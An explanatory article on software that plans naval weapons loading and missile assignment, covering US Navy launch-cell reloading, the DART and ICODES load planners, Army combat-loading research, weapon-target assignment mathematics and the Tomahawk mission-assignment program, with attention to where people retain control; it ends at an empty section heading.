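# AI systems that direct the loading, preparation and launch of weapons

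## The steps from magazine to launch, and who decides each one

AI systems that direct the loading, preparation and launch of weapons are computer programs that recommend or carry out decisions about a weapon from storage to firing. Much of the public argument about them concerns the firing, as does the definition in US policy, under which an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. But before a missile is fired, somebody chooses the region it goes to, the ship that carries it and the weapons left ashore to make room for it. Software can influence all of these choices before anyone has picked a target.

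On the US Navy's guided-missile destroyers, the whole sequence from magazine to launch takes place aboard one ship. Ships of the Arleigh Burke class, the Navy's main surface warship, keep their missiles in a vertical launching system, a set of launch cells sunk into the deck in blocks. Each cell usually holds one canister of one or more missiles, so the ship's magazine (its ammunition store) is also its launcher. Every cell used for a Tomahawk, the long-range cruise missile that the Navy fires at targets on land, leaves one fewer for the interceptors that protect the ship from aircraft and missiles.

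A warship can have to both attack and defend during one deployment. Between February and August 2026, the destroyer USS Spruance launched dozens of Tomahawks at military targets during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It also destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on the same deployment, according to Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026).

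The table lists the steps that take one Tomahawk from stockpile to launch, and notes where the steps for an interceptor differ. The times from tasking onwards are order-of-magnitude estimates, not official figures.

| Step | Who decides | How long it takes | Undoing it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation to a theatre | Defence secretary, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, regional commands | Months to years | Slow: ships or stocks must change oceans | Budgets, testimony, ship movements |
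| Load-out | Navy planners ashore | Finished before loading starts | Easy while it is still on paper | Almost nothing |
| Physical loading | Ammunition officer and handling team, working to the load-out | Up to half an hour per cell at a pier | About two weeks away from the fight | A crane and a canister, seldom the missile type |
| Assignment of a task | Commander's staff; the ship's own watch in air defence | Hours or days; seconds or minutes in air defence | Easy: a new order | Nothing at the time |
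| Loading of mission data | Strike planners and the ship's crew; ship's sensors and computers for an interceptor | Minutes to hours; almost none for an interceptor | Easy: a different plan | Nothing |
| Readying | Ship's crew, on the captain's orders | Minutes or less | Easy: the crew stand the weapon down | Very little |
| Release | The person entitled to order firing | Seconds | Nobody can put the missile back | The launch, the impact, sometimes a Navy statement |

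### Allocation and load-out

Officials far above the ship decide how stocks are allocated. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3110.06* (2019), an instruction on war reserves, requires stocks to match the strategic objectives in the defence secretary's guidance. Under it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, sets the order of priority. Another instruction, *DoDI 3000.04* (2009), covers the process for working out how many munitions the forces need. It applies to the armed services and to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world.

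These decisions are hard to reverse because missiles are scarce. Park's note for the Washington think tank CSIS, *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, cites a Washington Post report that the Navy fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks of the campaign. The Navy was due to receive 110 new ones in the 2026 fiscal year, so four weeks of firing used up more than seven years of deliveries at that rate. With stocks somewhere in the low 3,000s, Park judged that there were enough missiles for this war but saw a risk for other theatres, especially the Western Pacific.

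The load-out is the mix and number of weapons that a ship carries on a mission. Planners ashore settle it before the ship sails, for fighting that may not have started yet. In his April 2026 statement to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness* (Kilby, 2026), Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, explained that a ship must meet minimum requirements for armament, training, crew and material condition before it counts as ready for an emergency call from a combatant command. At the time, 66% of cruisers and destroyers met the standard. Above the minimum, the mix depends on a judgement about where the ship will go and who will attack it, and that judgement can quickly become outdated.

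The destroyer USS Thomas Hudner left Florida on 1 December 2025 for the Caribbean, where it supported a campaign against drug smuggling. It then crossed to European waters and ended the deployment launching Tomahawks at Iran (Ceder, 2026, *USS Thomas Hudner returns home from Operation Epic Fury, Southern Spear deployments*). Ceder does not report whether the ship reloaded on the way. If it did not, whoever filled its missile cells before it left Florida also decided, months ahead and perhaps without knowing it, how many Tomahawks it could fire at Iran.

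Outsiders can only estimate a load-out indirectly. Park calculated that 850 Tomahawks would fill about half of the launchers in the region, assuming two missile-carrying submarines were there alongside the destroyers. Because air-defence missiles occupy many of the destroyers' cells, Park reasoned that 850 could have been most of the Tomahawks in the region.

### Why a loaded ship is hard to change

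Loading is slow because the work is delicate. A crane has to hold each canister of explosives vertical while slowly lowering it into the launcher (Eckstein, 2023, *US Navy prioritizes 'game-changing' rearming capability for ships*). Loading one cell at a pier can take up to half an hour, and a destroyer has up to 96 cells (Naval News, 2024, *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test*). At half an hour per cell, one crane working nonstop would need two days to fill an empty 96-cell ship.

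Loading is also the one early step that people outside the Navy can watch, although what they learn varies. When a Navy cargo-handling battalion reloaded the destroyer USS Bulkeley in Scotland in May 2025, the official photo caption identified the missile as a Standard Missile 3 (Buliavac, 2025, *NCHB 5 Executes First-Ever VLS Reload at U.K. Site during Formidable Shield*). The Navy released less information about a demonstration for Japanese officers at Yokosuka on 29 October 2026. *Así es la recarga de misiles Mk 41 de un destructor* (OKDIARIO, 2026) describes a long blue container on a crane's cable and notes that the captions omit the type and number of missiles and the time the work took.

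Once a ship has sailed, a captain with too many Tomahawks and too few interceptors must keep that mix or return to port. Speaking about the fighting in the Red Sea, Carlos Del Toro, then Secretary of the Navy, said a reload took two weeks. TWZ's *Navy Warships Have To Leave Red Sea Fight For Weeks To Reload* gives the distances involved, about 1,900 miles to the Greek island of Crete and roughly 2,500 to either Bahrain or the British island of Diego Garcia. A ship making that trip with empty cells is partly undefended. Navy officials would not tell TWZ which ports the ships were using.

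The Iran war left Navy ships with fewer ports. *Diego Garcia port calls strain Navy ship maintenance* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relays reporting by Defense One and Military Times, says that the Navy's base in Bahrain was lost from the start of the conflict and that Diego Garcia was essentially the only port option left. The reporting covers port calls and repairs, not missiles, but a ship that needs new canisters has the same ports to choose from.

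The Navy has been trying to work around the problem for decades. In the 1980s it put cranes on some cruisers so that crews could reload at sea. The work was slow and dangerous, and the Navy stopped doing it after the Cold War. In 2022 it demonstrated a reload in sheltered water, which it reported in *Navy Demonstrates VLS Reload in San Diego Harbor* (2022).

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System* (2024) describes the open-ocean trial, held on 11 October 2024 off San Diego aboard the cruiser USS Chosin. The supply ship USNS Washington Chambers steamed alongside and sent an empty missile canister across on cables. Sailors on Chosin moved it along rails fixed to the launcher, tilted it upright with a hydraulic device (the Transferrable Reload At-sea Method, or TRAM) and lowered it into a cell. The Navy called this the first demonstration of TRAM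 on a warship under way in open ocean. Naval News pointed out at the time that the Navy did not say how long the work took or what a crew would do with used canisters.

Del Toro expected the equipment to start reaching the fleet in two to three years. In 2025, a crane vessel used a different method to reload both of a destroyer's magazines at the same time, but the ships were moored. As of 2026, American warships still had to return to port to reload, according to Naval News' *U.S. Congress Wants to Review At-Sea VLS Reloading Plans*, and members of the House Armed Services Committee, unsure when reloading at sea would be available, were asking the Navy for a briefing. Navy officials told Janes that crews now rearm faster at forward piers.

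A load-out is effectively fixed for weeks or months. If a program recommends a poor mix of weapons in March and a planner accepts it, the ship's crew may discover the error in June, but they won't be able to correct it.

### From task to release

From here on, nearly every step can be reversed until just before launch. For a planned strike, a commander's staff match a target to a weapon and assign the task to a ship. Planners prepare the mission data, which set the missile's destination and route, and the crew load the data. The crew then make the weapon and launcher ready to fire and wait for the order. A commander can change the target, swap the plan or cancel the strike by sending a message, with some loss of time.

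Ships launch air defence interceptors from the same cells, but with much less time. The target is already attacking the ship, and the ship's radar and computers supply the data. Tasking, data, readying and release can all happen within about a minute. A person may have only a few seconds for an interceptor launch, compared with an afternoon for a Tomahawk strike.

Little public information is available about these steps. Naval Today and Ceder report that the two destroyers fired Tomahawks at Iran, but neither describes how each missile was assigned its target or says whether AI had any part in that.

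Military theory separates command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, from control, which modifies conditions as events unfold (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). Of the seven steps, allocation, load-out and loading set initial conditions. A destroyer's captain inherits those conditions and exercises control over the remaining steps.

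### Three kinds of software, four functions

The term "AI" is too vague to describe the software that might be used in these steps. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people should specify which system they mean. For missiles and magazines, distinguishing three kinds of software is enough.

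A person gives an optimiser an objective and a set of constraints, and the program searches for the best answer that satisfies them. Suppose there are 96 cells, each holding at most one missile. Let *T* be the number of Tomahawks and *D* the number of interceptors, so that *T* + *D* ≤ 96. If the planner requires *D* ≥ 60 and asks for as many Tomahawks as possible, the answer is *T* = 36. That answer depends on the planner's judgement that at least 60 interceptors are needed. Anyone who wants to challenge the load-out can find that number and ask who chose it, but a constraint that nobody thought to write down is harder to spot.

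Developers train a learned model on examples, and it then classifies or predicts by returning a label or a probability, such as that a radar track is probably a missile or that a stock will probably run out in nine days. Wood and colleagues trace the same shift in decision-support systems, which recommend actions that a person must then order. These systems date from the 1970s and at first relied on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand, but machine learning has moved the work towards training on data. A reviewer can check a decision tree by reading it, but checking a learned model mostly means measuring how often it errs on test cases and judging whether real conditions at sea will resemble them.

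A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent, usually built on a language model, plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools, which may include optimisers and learned models. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent whose work is close to the allocation and tasking steps. It tracks the readiness of units across a theatre, and it queries logistics feeds and proposes new assignments without being asked. They add that an agent that selects which sources to query already holds some decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason with. A commander who approves or rejects every proposal may still never learn which feed the agent skipped.

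Automated systems can be classified by which part of the job they do, as well as by the kind of software they use. The standard scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, independently of the other three. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a planner who now reviews load-outs instead of composing them has a different job and can make different mistakes.

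Each of the seven steps contains all four functions. For the load-out, acquiring information means counting the missiles in store, analysis means estimating what the ship will face, selection means choosing the mix of missiles, and carrying out means loading them by crane. A navy could automate the first three and leave the crane to its sailors, and the work would look manual to someone watching from the pier. In air defence the division can be almost the reverse, where the radar and launcher work automatically and a person makes only the selection, in a short time.

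### Where a person can step in

Four terms describe the human side, and each fits some of the steps better than others.

*Human in the loop* means that a step does not happen until a person approves it. A planned Tomahawk strike has a human in the loop at release, because the missile stays in its cell until someone orders the launch. A planner who must approve a computer's proposed load-out is also in the loop, but months earlier and with far more time to think.

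*Human on the loop* means that the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. Of the seven steps, the release of an interceptor works this way when a ship's defences are in an automatic mode. How effective the supervision is depends on how many seconds the supervisor has to intervene and what the display shows.

A *hold point* is a step at which work stops until a named person has checked it and signed. Physical loading suits hold points because it is slow and comes in discrete units. The U.S. Navy's *Operations Billet Specialty*, an undated training template, gives a set sequence for moving ammunition on and off a fictional ship, USS Foreversail. It also includes safety procedures, a list of the personnel required, a space for a lieutenant's name and a checklist. Signing the checklist would be a hold point if the lieutenant had to do it before the next canister could move.

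*Release authority* is the right to order that a weapon be fired. For a strike on land, the order comes down a chain of command to the ship. When missiles are heading for the ship, the captain or an officer acting for the captain can give the order.

None of these arrangements guarantees that the person actually makes the decision. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, among the common objections to decision-support systems. Richard and colleagues warn against treating an operator's mere presence as oversight. Both problems get worse when the operator sees only the end of the process.

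A captain with release authority can prevent a launch by refusing to fire, whatever any program recommended. But refusing cannot put an interceptor in a cell that holds a Tomahawk, or restore a target that an earlier filter removed from the list, and a captain under attack may have no safe way to refuse. As software moves into the earlier steps, a person may still give the order to fire but no longer choose which weapons and targets are available, which could limit that person's control over the outcome.

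## Software that plans how ships are loaded

The US military has used software since 1991 to plan how to move its forces to a war. The programs in this section deal with cargo, which includes vehicles, ammunition and supplies. Choosing the missiles for a warship's own launch cells is a separate decision. Load-planning software is the closest documented match to a machine that coordinates the loading of military ships, and its users have described in some detail which tasks they give it.

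### DART and the Gulf War

In 1990, as US forces gathered in Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War, Ted Kral of the contractor BBN Technologies proposed a program to help people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. Hedberg (2002) describes the result, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), as a landmark application of AI. BBN and its partners built a prototype in eight weeks, and US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, received it in 1991.

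DART automatically made and checked schedules. A movement plan can fail because it needs more transport than is available on a given day, or because one late shipment delays others. DART let planners quickly test a plan for these problems, change it and test it again. The planners still decided which plan to use.

According to Hedberg, Victor Reis, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, claimed that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within months. The claim defended his own agency's budget, so it is weak evidence of the actual savings. The line of work did last, though. RTX's *Planning, Modeling & Logistics* lists two other BBN planning programs as Transportation Command programs of record, which means they have an official place in the budget.

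DART could help planners schedule cargo shipments by sea, but people still had to work out where each vehicle would go on the deck. In the same war, the Army found that planning ship loads by hand slowed operations because ships and cargo kept changing after the planners had finished.

### ICODES and its five agents

That experience led to the Integrated Computerized Deployment System (ICODES), which the Pentagon has used since 1997. Pohl and Morosoff give a second reason in *ICODES* (2011), which is that the department could no longer afford enough people to plan loads manually. ICODES produces load plans, which specify where each item goes on a ship and the order of loading and unloading. Under US defence transport rules, it is "the single DoD system to complete load plans for sealift, airlift and rail" (Kirschenman, McConnell and King, *Automated Vessel Selection and Combat Load Planning*,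 2024).

The ship-loading version has five software agents, for stowage, stability, access, cargo data and hazardous materials. Each is a module with detailed knowledge of one subject, much narrower than an AI agent built on a language model. The modules react to changes in a shared model of the ship and its cargo and don't exchange messages directly. If a planner moves a truck, the stability module recalculates the ship's balance and the access module checks whether the truck can still reach its place.

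In User Stow mode, one of two ways to use ICODES, planners place the cargo themselves and the agents check it. When an agent finds a violation, a red border appears around its icon. The planner can open an explanation and can leave the violation in the plan.

In Assisted Stow mode, the planner sets preferences and restrictions, and the software places the cargo. Pohl and Morosoff say that the plan is guaranteed to contain no violations. ICODES leaves off any item that it cannot place without a violation and lists it for the planner. It also resolves some conflicts without alerting the planner. For example, if a vehicle cannot get through a door, the Stow Agent tries another area. This avoids many trivial alerts, but the planner reviews a finished layout without seeing which alternatives the software rejected.

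ICODES saves planners a lot of time, if its developers' figures are right. Pohl, who worked at the university centre that helped build it, and Morosoff report that it cut the time needed for a load plan from at least two days to about three hours. Marine Corps specialists reported that planning for a force on 10 to 14 ships took about 14 hours, down from five to seven days.

### From cargo list to load plan

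A planner normally starts by importing a cargo list from another military system. The Cargo Agent compares each entry with a library of more than 20,000 items and warns of discrepancies. According to Pohl and Morosoff, this check is usually complete and reliable only for dimensions and weight. A record that gives a container's size and weight correctly but its contents wrongly could therefore pass, and the software would apply the safety rules for the contents listed.

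The cargo list usually changes during planning. Before ICODES, planners might receive up to 30 updates while they prepared one plan, and each update restarted a cycle of checks by different specialists. ICODES can merge a new list into the existing plan within minutes.

ICODES represents each deck as a set of stowage areas with pillars, fire lanes and places where nothing may stand. The Stow Agent checks that items do not overlap and that they fit under the ceiling with a safety margin. The Access Agent checks the route to each position through ramps, doors, hatches and lifts, because an item can fit in its space and still be impossible to move there.

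Even a good plan leaves a lot of the deck empty, because crews need room to manoeuvre vehicles and tie them down, and both the cargo and the hull are irregularly shaped. Longhorn, Baybordi and colleagues (2022) report in *Determining the best ship loading strategy during military deployments* that planners have historically assumed that cargo could occupy 65% to 75% of a ship's capacity.

Weight imposes another limit. Along the length of the ship, the cargo's centre of gravity is

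*B* = (*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

where *m* is the weight of each item and *x* its position. ICODES makes the same kind of calculation from side to side and from top to bottom, and adds the ship's own weight and ballast. It also checks the stress on the decks and hull. If the planned loading order would make a deck sag in the middle, the Stow Agent starts with the ends instead. Pohl and Morosoff say that before ICODES, careless weight distribution eventually caused stress fractures in several classes of ship.

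The Hazard Agent matters most for ammunition. It checks whether each dangerous item is on a permitted deck and far enough from other dangerous items. Such rules keep incompatible explosives apart, so an accident with one is less likely to set off another. For a container, the agent takes into account the hazard category of everything inside. Software cannot settle every case, because someone who knows the risks at sea sometimes has to interpret the regulations.

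The last consideration is the order of unloading. If a ship has one ramp, the vehicle that must leave first should go on last. Planners can abandon this order to fit in more cargo when the ship will unload in an ordinary port, but not when it will unload on a defended beach. The military then uses combat loading, which puts quick unloading in fighting order ahead of saving space. A Pacific Fleet report from the Korean War described the result of a failed sequence as a "dangerous concentration of non-segregated cargo around the unloading point".

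### When two constraints conflict

Suppose a ship has a single lane with five slots, numbered from the ramp. The landing force needs a breaching vehicle first, to clear obstacles, and then a tank, an air-defence launcher, an ammunition truck and a fuel truck. The first two weigh 60 tonnes each and the others 20 tonnes each. To keep the ship balanced, the cargo's centre of gravity must lie between 2.75 and 3.25, which is within a quarter of a slot of the middle.

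The score in the table follows a weighting rule from the Army-funded research described below. It multiplies each vehicle's slot number by its urgency, from 5 for the breaching vehicle down to 1 for the fuel truck, and adds the results. A lower score is better. (The researchers also give smaller weights to keeping units together, which the example ignores.)

| Layout | Slot 1 (ramp) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Centre of gravity | Score |
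|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of need | Breaching vehicle | Tank | Launcher | Ammunition | Fuel | 2.33, unsafe | 35 |
| Tank moved back | Breaching vehicle | Launcher | Ammunition | Tank | Fuel | 2.78, safe | 38 |
| Launcher moved forward | Launcher | Breaching vehicle | Tank | Ammunition | Fuel | 2.78, safe | 38 |

The order that the landing force wants puts too much weight near the ramp. Two safe layouts tie for the best score but would produce quite different landings. One moves the tank back, so the breaching vehicle comes off at once but the tank waits behind two trucks. The other moves the launcher forward, which keeps the two heavy vehicles together, but neither comes off first.

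The formula doesn't determine which to choose, so a planner has to decide based on the commander's priorities or ask whether the ship can shift ballast to keep the original order. In User Stow mode, the planner could also leave the unsafe layout in the file with its warning showing.

How much the commander learns about such a choice depends on the planner. Pohl and Morosoff quote a Marine captain who recalled that commanders on his deployment never used ICODES themselves, but saw briefing slides copied from it. If the slides show only one safe layout, the commander may not realise there was a second.

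### The Army's work on combat loading

ICODES detects unsafe plans well but does not look for the plan that best suits a landing. Its automatic layouts often put urgent vehicles behind less urgent ones or deep inside the ship, according to Kirschenman, Constantino and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Combat Loading to Strengthen LSCO Readiness* (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations). Planners then have to rearrange the deck by hand.

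The lead researcher, William Kirschenman, is an Army major who did the work as a doctoral student at North Carolina State University. Kirschenman says in Peake's university press release, *Cracking the Packing Code*, that wargaming amphibious landings showed him how hard it was to keep a unit in the right order. The Army funded the research and owns the resulting intellectual property.

*Enhancing Military Load Planning* (Kirschenman, Heese and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which planners rank groups of equipment, and then the items within each group. An optimiser tries to place urgent items near the exit and keep each group together, while keeping the centre of gravity inside a permitted box. It is the same type of optimiser that a planner might use for a load-out, and it does not learn from past loads.

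Solving the whole deck at once takes too long, because each added item multiplies the possible arrangements. The researchers' preferred method arranges only seven items at a time, starting with the seven most urgent. It then fixes the position of the first, adds the eighth and solves again, continuing down the list. Each round has a limit of five seconds.

This produces a well-ordered deck that is often unbalanced, because the software doesn't consider the whole ship in any single round. A repair stage then releases six items and rearranges them, leaving everything else in place. If that fails, it releases a seventh, then an eighth. One version of the repair starts with the least urgent items, so that the vehicles near the ramp are the last to move.

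The team built 70 test loads from the equipment of roughly two armoured brigades. The simulated ships came from six classes:

- the Navy's Whidbey Island and Harpers Ferry dock landing ships
- its Wasp and America amphibious assault ships
- the Army's General Frank S. Besson logistics support vessels and Runnymede landing craft

The loads ranged from 10 to 111 items. With four balance limits for each load, there were 280 tests.

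Solving everything at once produced a balanced layout in 60% of the tests and took 366.8 seconds on average. The seven-item method with repair succeeded in 97.5% and averaged 167.5 seconds. That success rate somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because it counts a test as solved if any of four repair rules worked. The best single settings for this method succeeded in 89.7% of the tests, which is about what a planner could expect from running the program once.

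Keeping a ship balanced can make it harder to land cargo in the order needed for fighting. In a six-item demonstration that included one artificially heavy vehicle, the strictest balance limit made the score for urgency and grouping about 13% worse than with no limit. Kirschenman and Heese's team treat balance as a fixed requirement, so they compromise on the landing order when the two conflict.

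It is less clear how well the method would work on a real ship. The researchers had no stability data for the vessels and assumed that the ideal centre of gravity was the middle of the deck. They tested the separation of hazardous cargo on only two small loads, each with three items kept at least 60 inches apart. A warehouse of mixed munitions would be a much harder test. The method also plans for one ship at a time, after someone has decided what that ship will carry. In 2024 Kirschenman, McConnell and King had hoped for a model that would also choose the ships and divide a landing force among them, but that is left to future research.

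The published results give the computer's running time but no comparison with human planners, so any figure for staff hours saved would be a guess. According to the Army article, the method should reduce manual rework, which seems plausible given how planners currently use ICODES.

Planners would still define the groups, rank them, weigh the risks and adjust the layout with the units that will use it. The article presents the computer's plan as a starting point for this work and does not describe a formal approval step. Requiring approval before loading would still be useful, particularly if planners get used to layouts that need few corrections.

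### Tapestry's AI tools

In 2019, Boeing won a renewed contract to improve and maintain ICODES, according to ASDNews' *Boeing Awarded US Military Load Planning and Tracking Sustainment Contract* (2019). Boeing's subsidiary Tapestry Solutions also sells Boeing Load Planner, a related product for commercial users. In its brochure, Tapestry Solutions (2025) says the product continuously monitors the user's plan and responds with warnings, recommendations and notices of violations.

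Tapestry has also been developing AI features for military users, called the Transportation Intelligence Environment. Boeing (2025) says the system organises past load plans into a data store for machine learning and lets generative AI search ICODES documentation. The prototypes include an assistant for entering and checking cargo data, a tool for custom reports and a chatbot that answers users' questions. The government chose eight of nine experimental functions for full development, with a target in-service date of June 2026.

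All of this is Boeing's description of its own product, and it gives no error rates. The cargo assistant needs the closest testing because every later check relies on the cargo data. If it suggested the wrong hazard category and a tired planner accepted it, the Hazard Agent could approve an unsafe position even while working as designed. Learning from past plans carries a different risk, because those plans may include habits that suited peacetime ports but would be dangerous on a defended beach.

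### Cranes and crews

In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, these programs automate much of the analysis and some of the selection, while people do all the loading. Pohl and Morosoff note that commercial stevedores may do this work under contract, and that their aims can differ from the military's. For instance, a contractor may care most about finishing on time, while the unit on board needs its vehicles kept together.

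People with handheld devices then confirm where each item ended up. At ports with wireless links, these reports update a computer in the command centre almost immediately, so staff can notice a misplaced hazardous item in time to move it. The reports give the software better information, but it does not control the cranes.

Machines have begun to do some of the physical work elsewhere. The U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* describes an April 2025 experiment in which uncrewed boats ran a resupply mission from ship to shore and an uncrewed ground vehicle full of supplies drove off a boat autonomously. The cargo was not missiles, and driving a vehicle off a boat is far simpler than lowering a missile canister into a launch cell.

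None of the accounts of ICODES, the Army's research or Tapestry's tools shows AI directing the physical loading of missiles. The Navy's published accounts of rearming its destroyers and cruisers, in which sailors and crane operators handle the canisters, do not show this either. A classified or unpublicised system could exist, but the public evidence supports only the claim that software helps people plan military cargo loads.

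## Choosing which missiles each ship carries and fires

ICODES starts from a cargo list that someone else has written. For a warship's missiles, writing that list is the hard part, because a destroyer has at most 96 launch cells and its crew can't refill them at sea. After the ships sail, a commander also has to decide which ship should fire which missile. Wartime systems such as Israel's Fire Factory and the Pentagon's Maven also match munitions to targets, but the US Navy's researchers have published the mathematics behind their own system.

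*Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that assigns Tomahawks to ships, including its equations. Most of the team worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where serving officers study for higher degrees. The program solves a specialised problem related to one that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s.

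### The weapon-target assignment problem

Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical problem of deciding which weapons to use against which targets. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it as minimising

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

where Σⱼ means adding up over all the targets, Πᵢ means multiplying over all the types of weapon, and ^ marks a power. The other symbols are:

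- *V*ⱼ, the value of target *j*
- *p*ᵢⱼ, the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys target *j*
- *x*ᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type *i* that the planner sends to target *j*, which must be a whole number

For each type of weapon, the total sent to all targets can't exceed the number available, *W*ᵢ. The formula gives the target value expected to survive the attack, so a lower result is better.

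Suppose a commander has two weapons, each with a 0.6 chance of destroying either of two targets, and the targets are worth 10 and 6. Firing one weapon at each target leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4. Firing both at the more valuable target leaves 10 × 0.4² + 6 = 7.6, which is worse. A second weapon fired at the same target matters only if the first one misses, so it removes 2.4 of expected value, compared with 3.6 if it is fired at the other target. Firing both at the first target would be better only if that target were worth more than two and a half times as much as the second.

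The multiplication assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently. If both missiles fly to the same wrong coordinates, the second does not increase the chance of success, but the calculated chance still rises.

The formula also gives no value to an unfired weapon. Any extra shot with some chance of success lowers the total, so the best solution fires every weapon that could hit something, even if the only remaining target is nearly worthless. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) addresses this by also counting the cost of the weapons. If each weapon in the example costs 4 on the same scale, the commander should fire one at the more valuable target and keep the other, because a second shot would lower the total by only 3.6.

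Norkin also lets the planner set a minimum chance of success for a particular target. If a commander requires at least an 80% chance of destroying the first target, both weapons must be aimed at it, and the expected surviving value rises from 6.4 to 7.6. That plan is worse on average, but it may be right if the first target is a launcher that is about to fire.

Large versions of the problem used to be difficult to solve. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that it is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with 80 of each, and came close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (2025), Bertsimas and Paskov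 report handling 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

Those results apply to the static version, in which planners know every target in advance and fire everything in a single round. Researchers are still working on versions that change during a battle. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes methods that update the pairings after each round, and proposes a way to divide the calculation among several units with little communication. For a planned strike, deciding how much each target and each unfired missile is worth is now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

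### Matching Tomahawks to ships

A Tomahawk strike plan specifies the number and type of missiles each target needs. The Tomahawk Strike Coordinator, usually a lieutenant commander or commander, works out which ships should supply them and takes one or more proposals to fleet command for approval. A separate program on each ship then picks the individual missile. If a ship can't carry out a task, it sends an exception report. Some newer Tomahawks can accept new instructions in flight, so their assignments can change after launch.

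Coordinators used to match missiles to missions by hand. Kuykendall (1998), in *Optimizing selection of Tomahawk Cruise Missiles*, warned that this could cause delays and inefficient matches. The thesis was early in more than a decade of work at the Naval Postgraduate School. Brown, Newman and colleagues (2005), in *Optimizing Tomahawk Strikes*, aim to carry out each strike efficiently while keeping "residual firepower", the ability to strike again.

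Residual firepower depends on more than the number of missiles left. In an example from Newman and colleagues, a destroyer and a cruiser each carry four Tomahawks in one half of a launcher module, where only one missile can power up at a time. The destroyer has two missiles of type T1, one T2 and one T3, while the cruiser has one T1, two T2s and one T3. A T1 can do everything a T2 can and more. Two tasks have the same launch time, so each ship must take one. One task requires a T1, and a T2 is enough for the other.

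| Assignment | Left on the destroyer | Left on the cruiser | Could launch two T1s together next time | Could launch two T2s together next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer fires a T2, cruiser fires a T1 | T1, T1, T3 | T2, T2, T3 | No | No |
| Destroyer fires a T1, cruiser fires a T2 | T1, T2, T3 | T1, T2, T3 | Yes | Yes |

Both assignments send the same types of missile at the same targets. But if the destroyer fires its T2, the remaining T1s are all in one half-module, and so are the remaining T2s. The classical formula would rate the two assignments equally because it counts only the targets in the current plan.

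The example also shows why each missile's cell matters. Fleet command chooses the number and types of Tomahawks for each ship, then the weapon station and the ship's commander decide where each one goes. For cruisers and destroyers, a Navy computer program suggests exact positions that account for the launcher's limits. The program is a rare public example of working software for filling a warship's launch cells, but it only suggests positions for Tomahawks that people have already chosen.

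### Eight goals in order

Most of the variables in the Tomahawk program are yes-or-no choices. For every missile a task requires, a variable equals 1 if a given ship supplies it and 0 if not. Other variables record which type of missile the ship would use, which half-module the missile would come from, and whether the requirement remains unfilled.

A task can require up to three kinds of missile. The *primary* missile is the one planned for the target. A *ready spare* on the same ship can replace a primary that fails to launch, and a *backup* is assigned on a different ship in case the first ship can't fire enough missiles.

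The program can't use more missiles of a type than a half-module holds, or give one half-module two tasks with overlapping launch times. It must fill a whole task or leave it out. It considers only ships that are within range, because it doesn't plan their movements. The coordinator can also exclude any ship or insist on a particular one. The heading over the program's constraints in the paper's appendix lists the "whim of TSC" (the coordinator) alongside physical and policy requirements.

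The researchers interviewed strike coordinators, their commanding officers and senior naval officials to find out what makes one permitted plan better than another. They arrived at eight goals, in this order:

1. Leave as few missile requirements as possible unfilled.
2. Avoid ships that are busy with other duties.
3. Fire first from ships that will soon leave the region.
4. Leave the other ships with similar numbers of missiles.
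5. Spread the primary missiles across many ships, so that losing one ship does less harm.
6. Spread the backup missiles in the same way.
7. Avoid using a more capable missile than the task needs.
8. Keep the most valuable set of missiles ready for another salvo.

Goals 3, 4, 7 and 8 are mostly about the next strike. A ship that fires its best missiles now may have nothing suitable for a later target, and it might not be able to reload for weeks.

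Newman and colleagues combine the goals in two ways. The weighted method multiplies the score for each goal by a weight and adds the results. The ranked method finds the best possible result for the first goal, turns it into a constraint, and repeats this for each remaining goal in order.

Strict ranking can produce strange plans. The program would reduce the force's ability to fire a second salvo by any amount to avoid disturbing one busy ship. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest letting each higher goal slip by a set fraction, which somebody must then choose. They also write that there is "no way to avoid some subjective judgment" in setting the weights for the weighted method. Even goal 8 on its own depends on someone's estimate of how much each type of missile is worth.

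### Comparison with officers' plans

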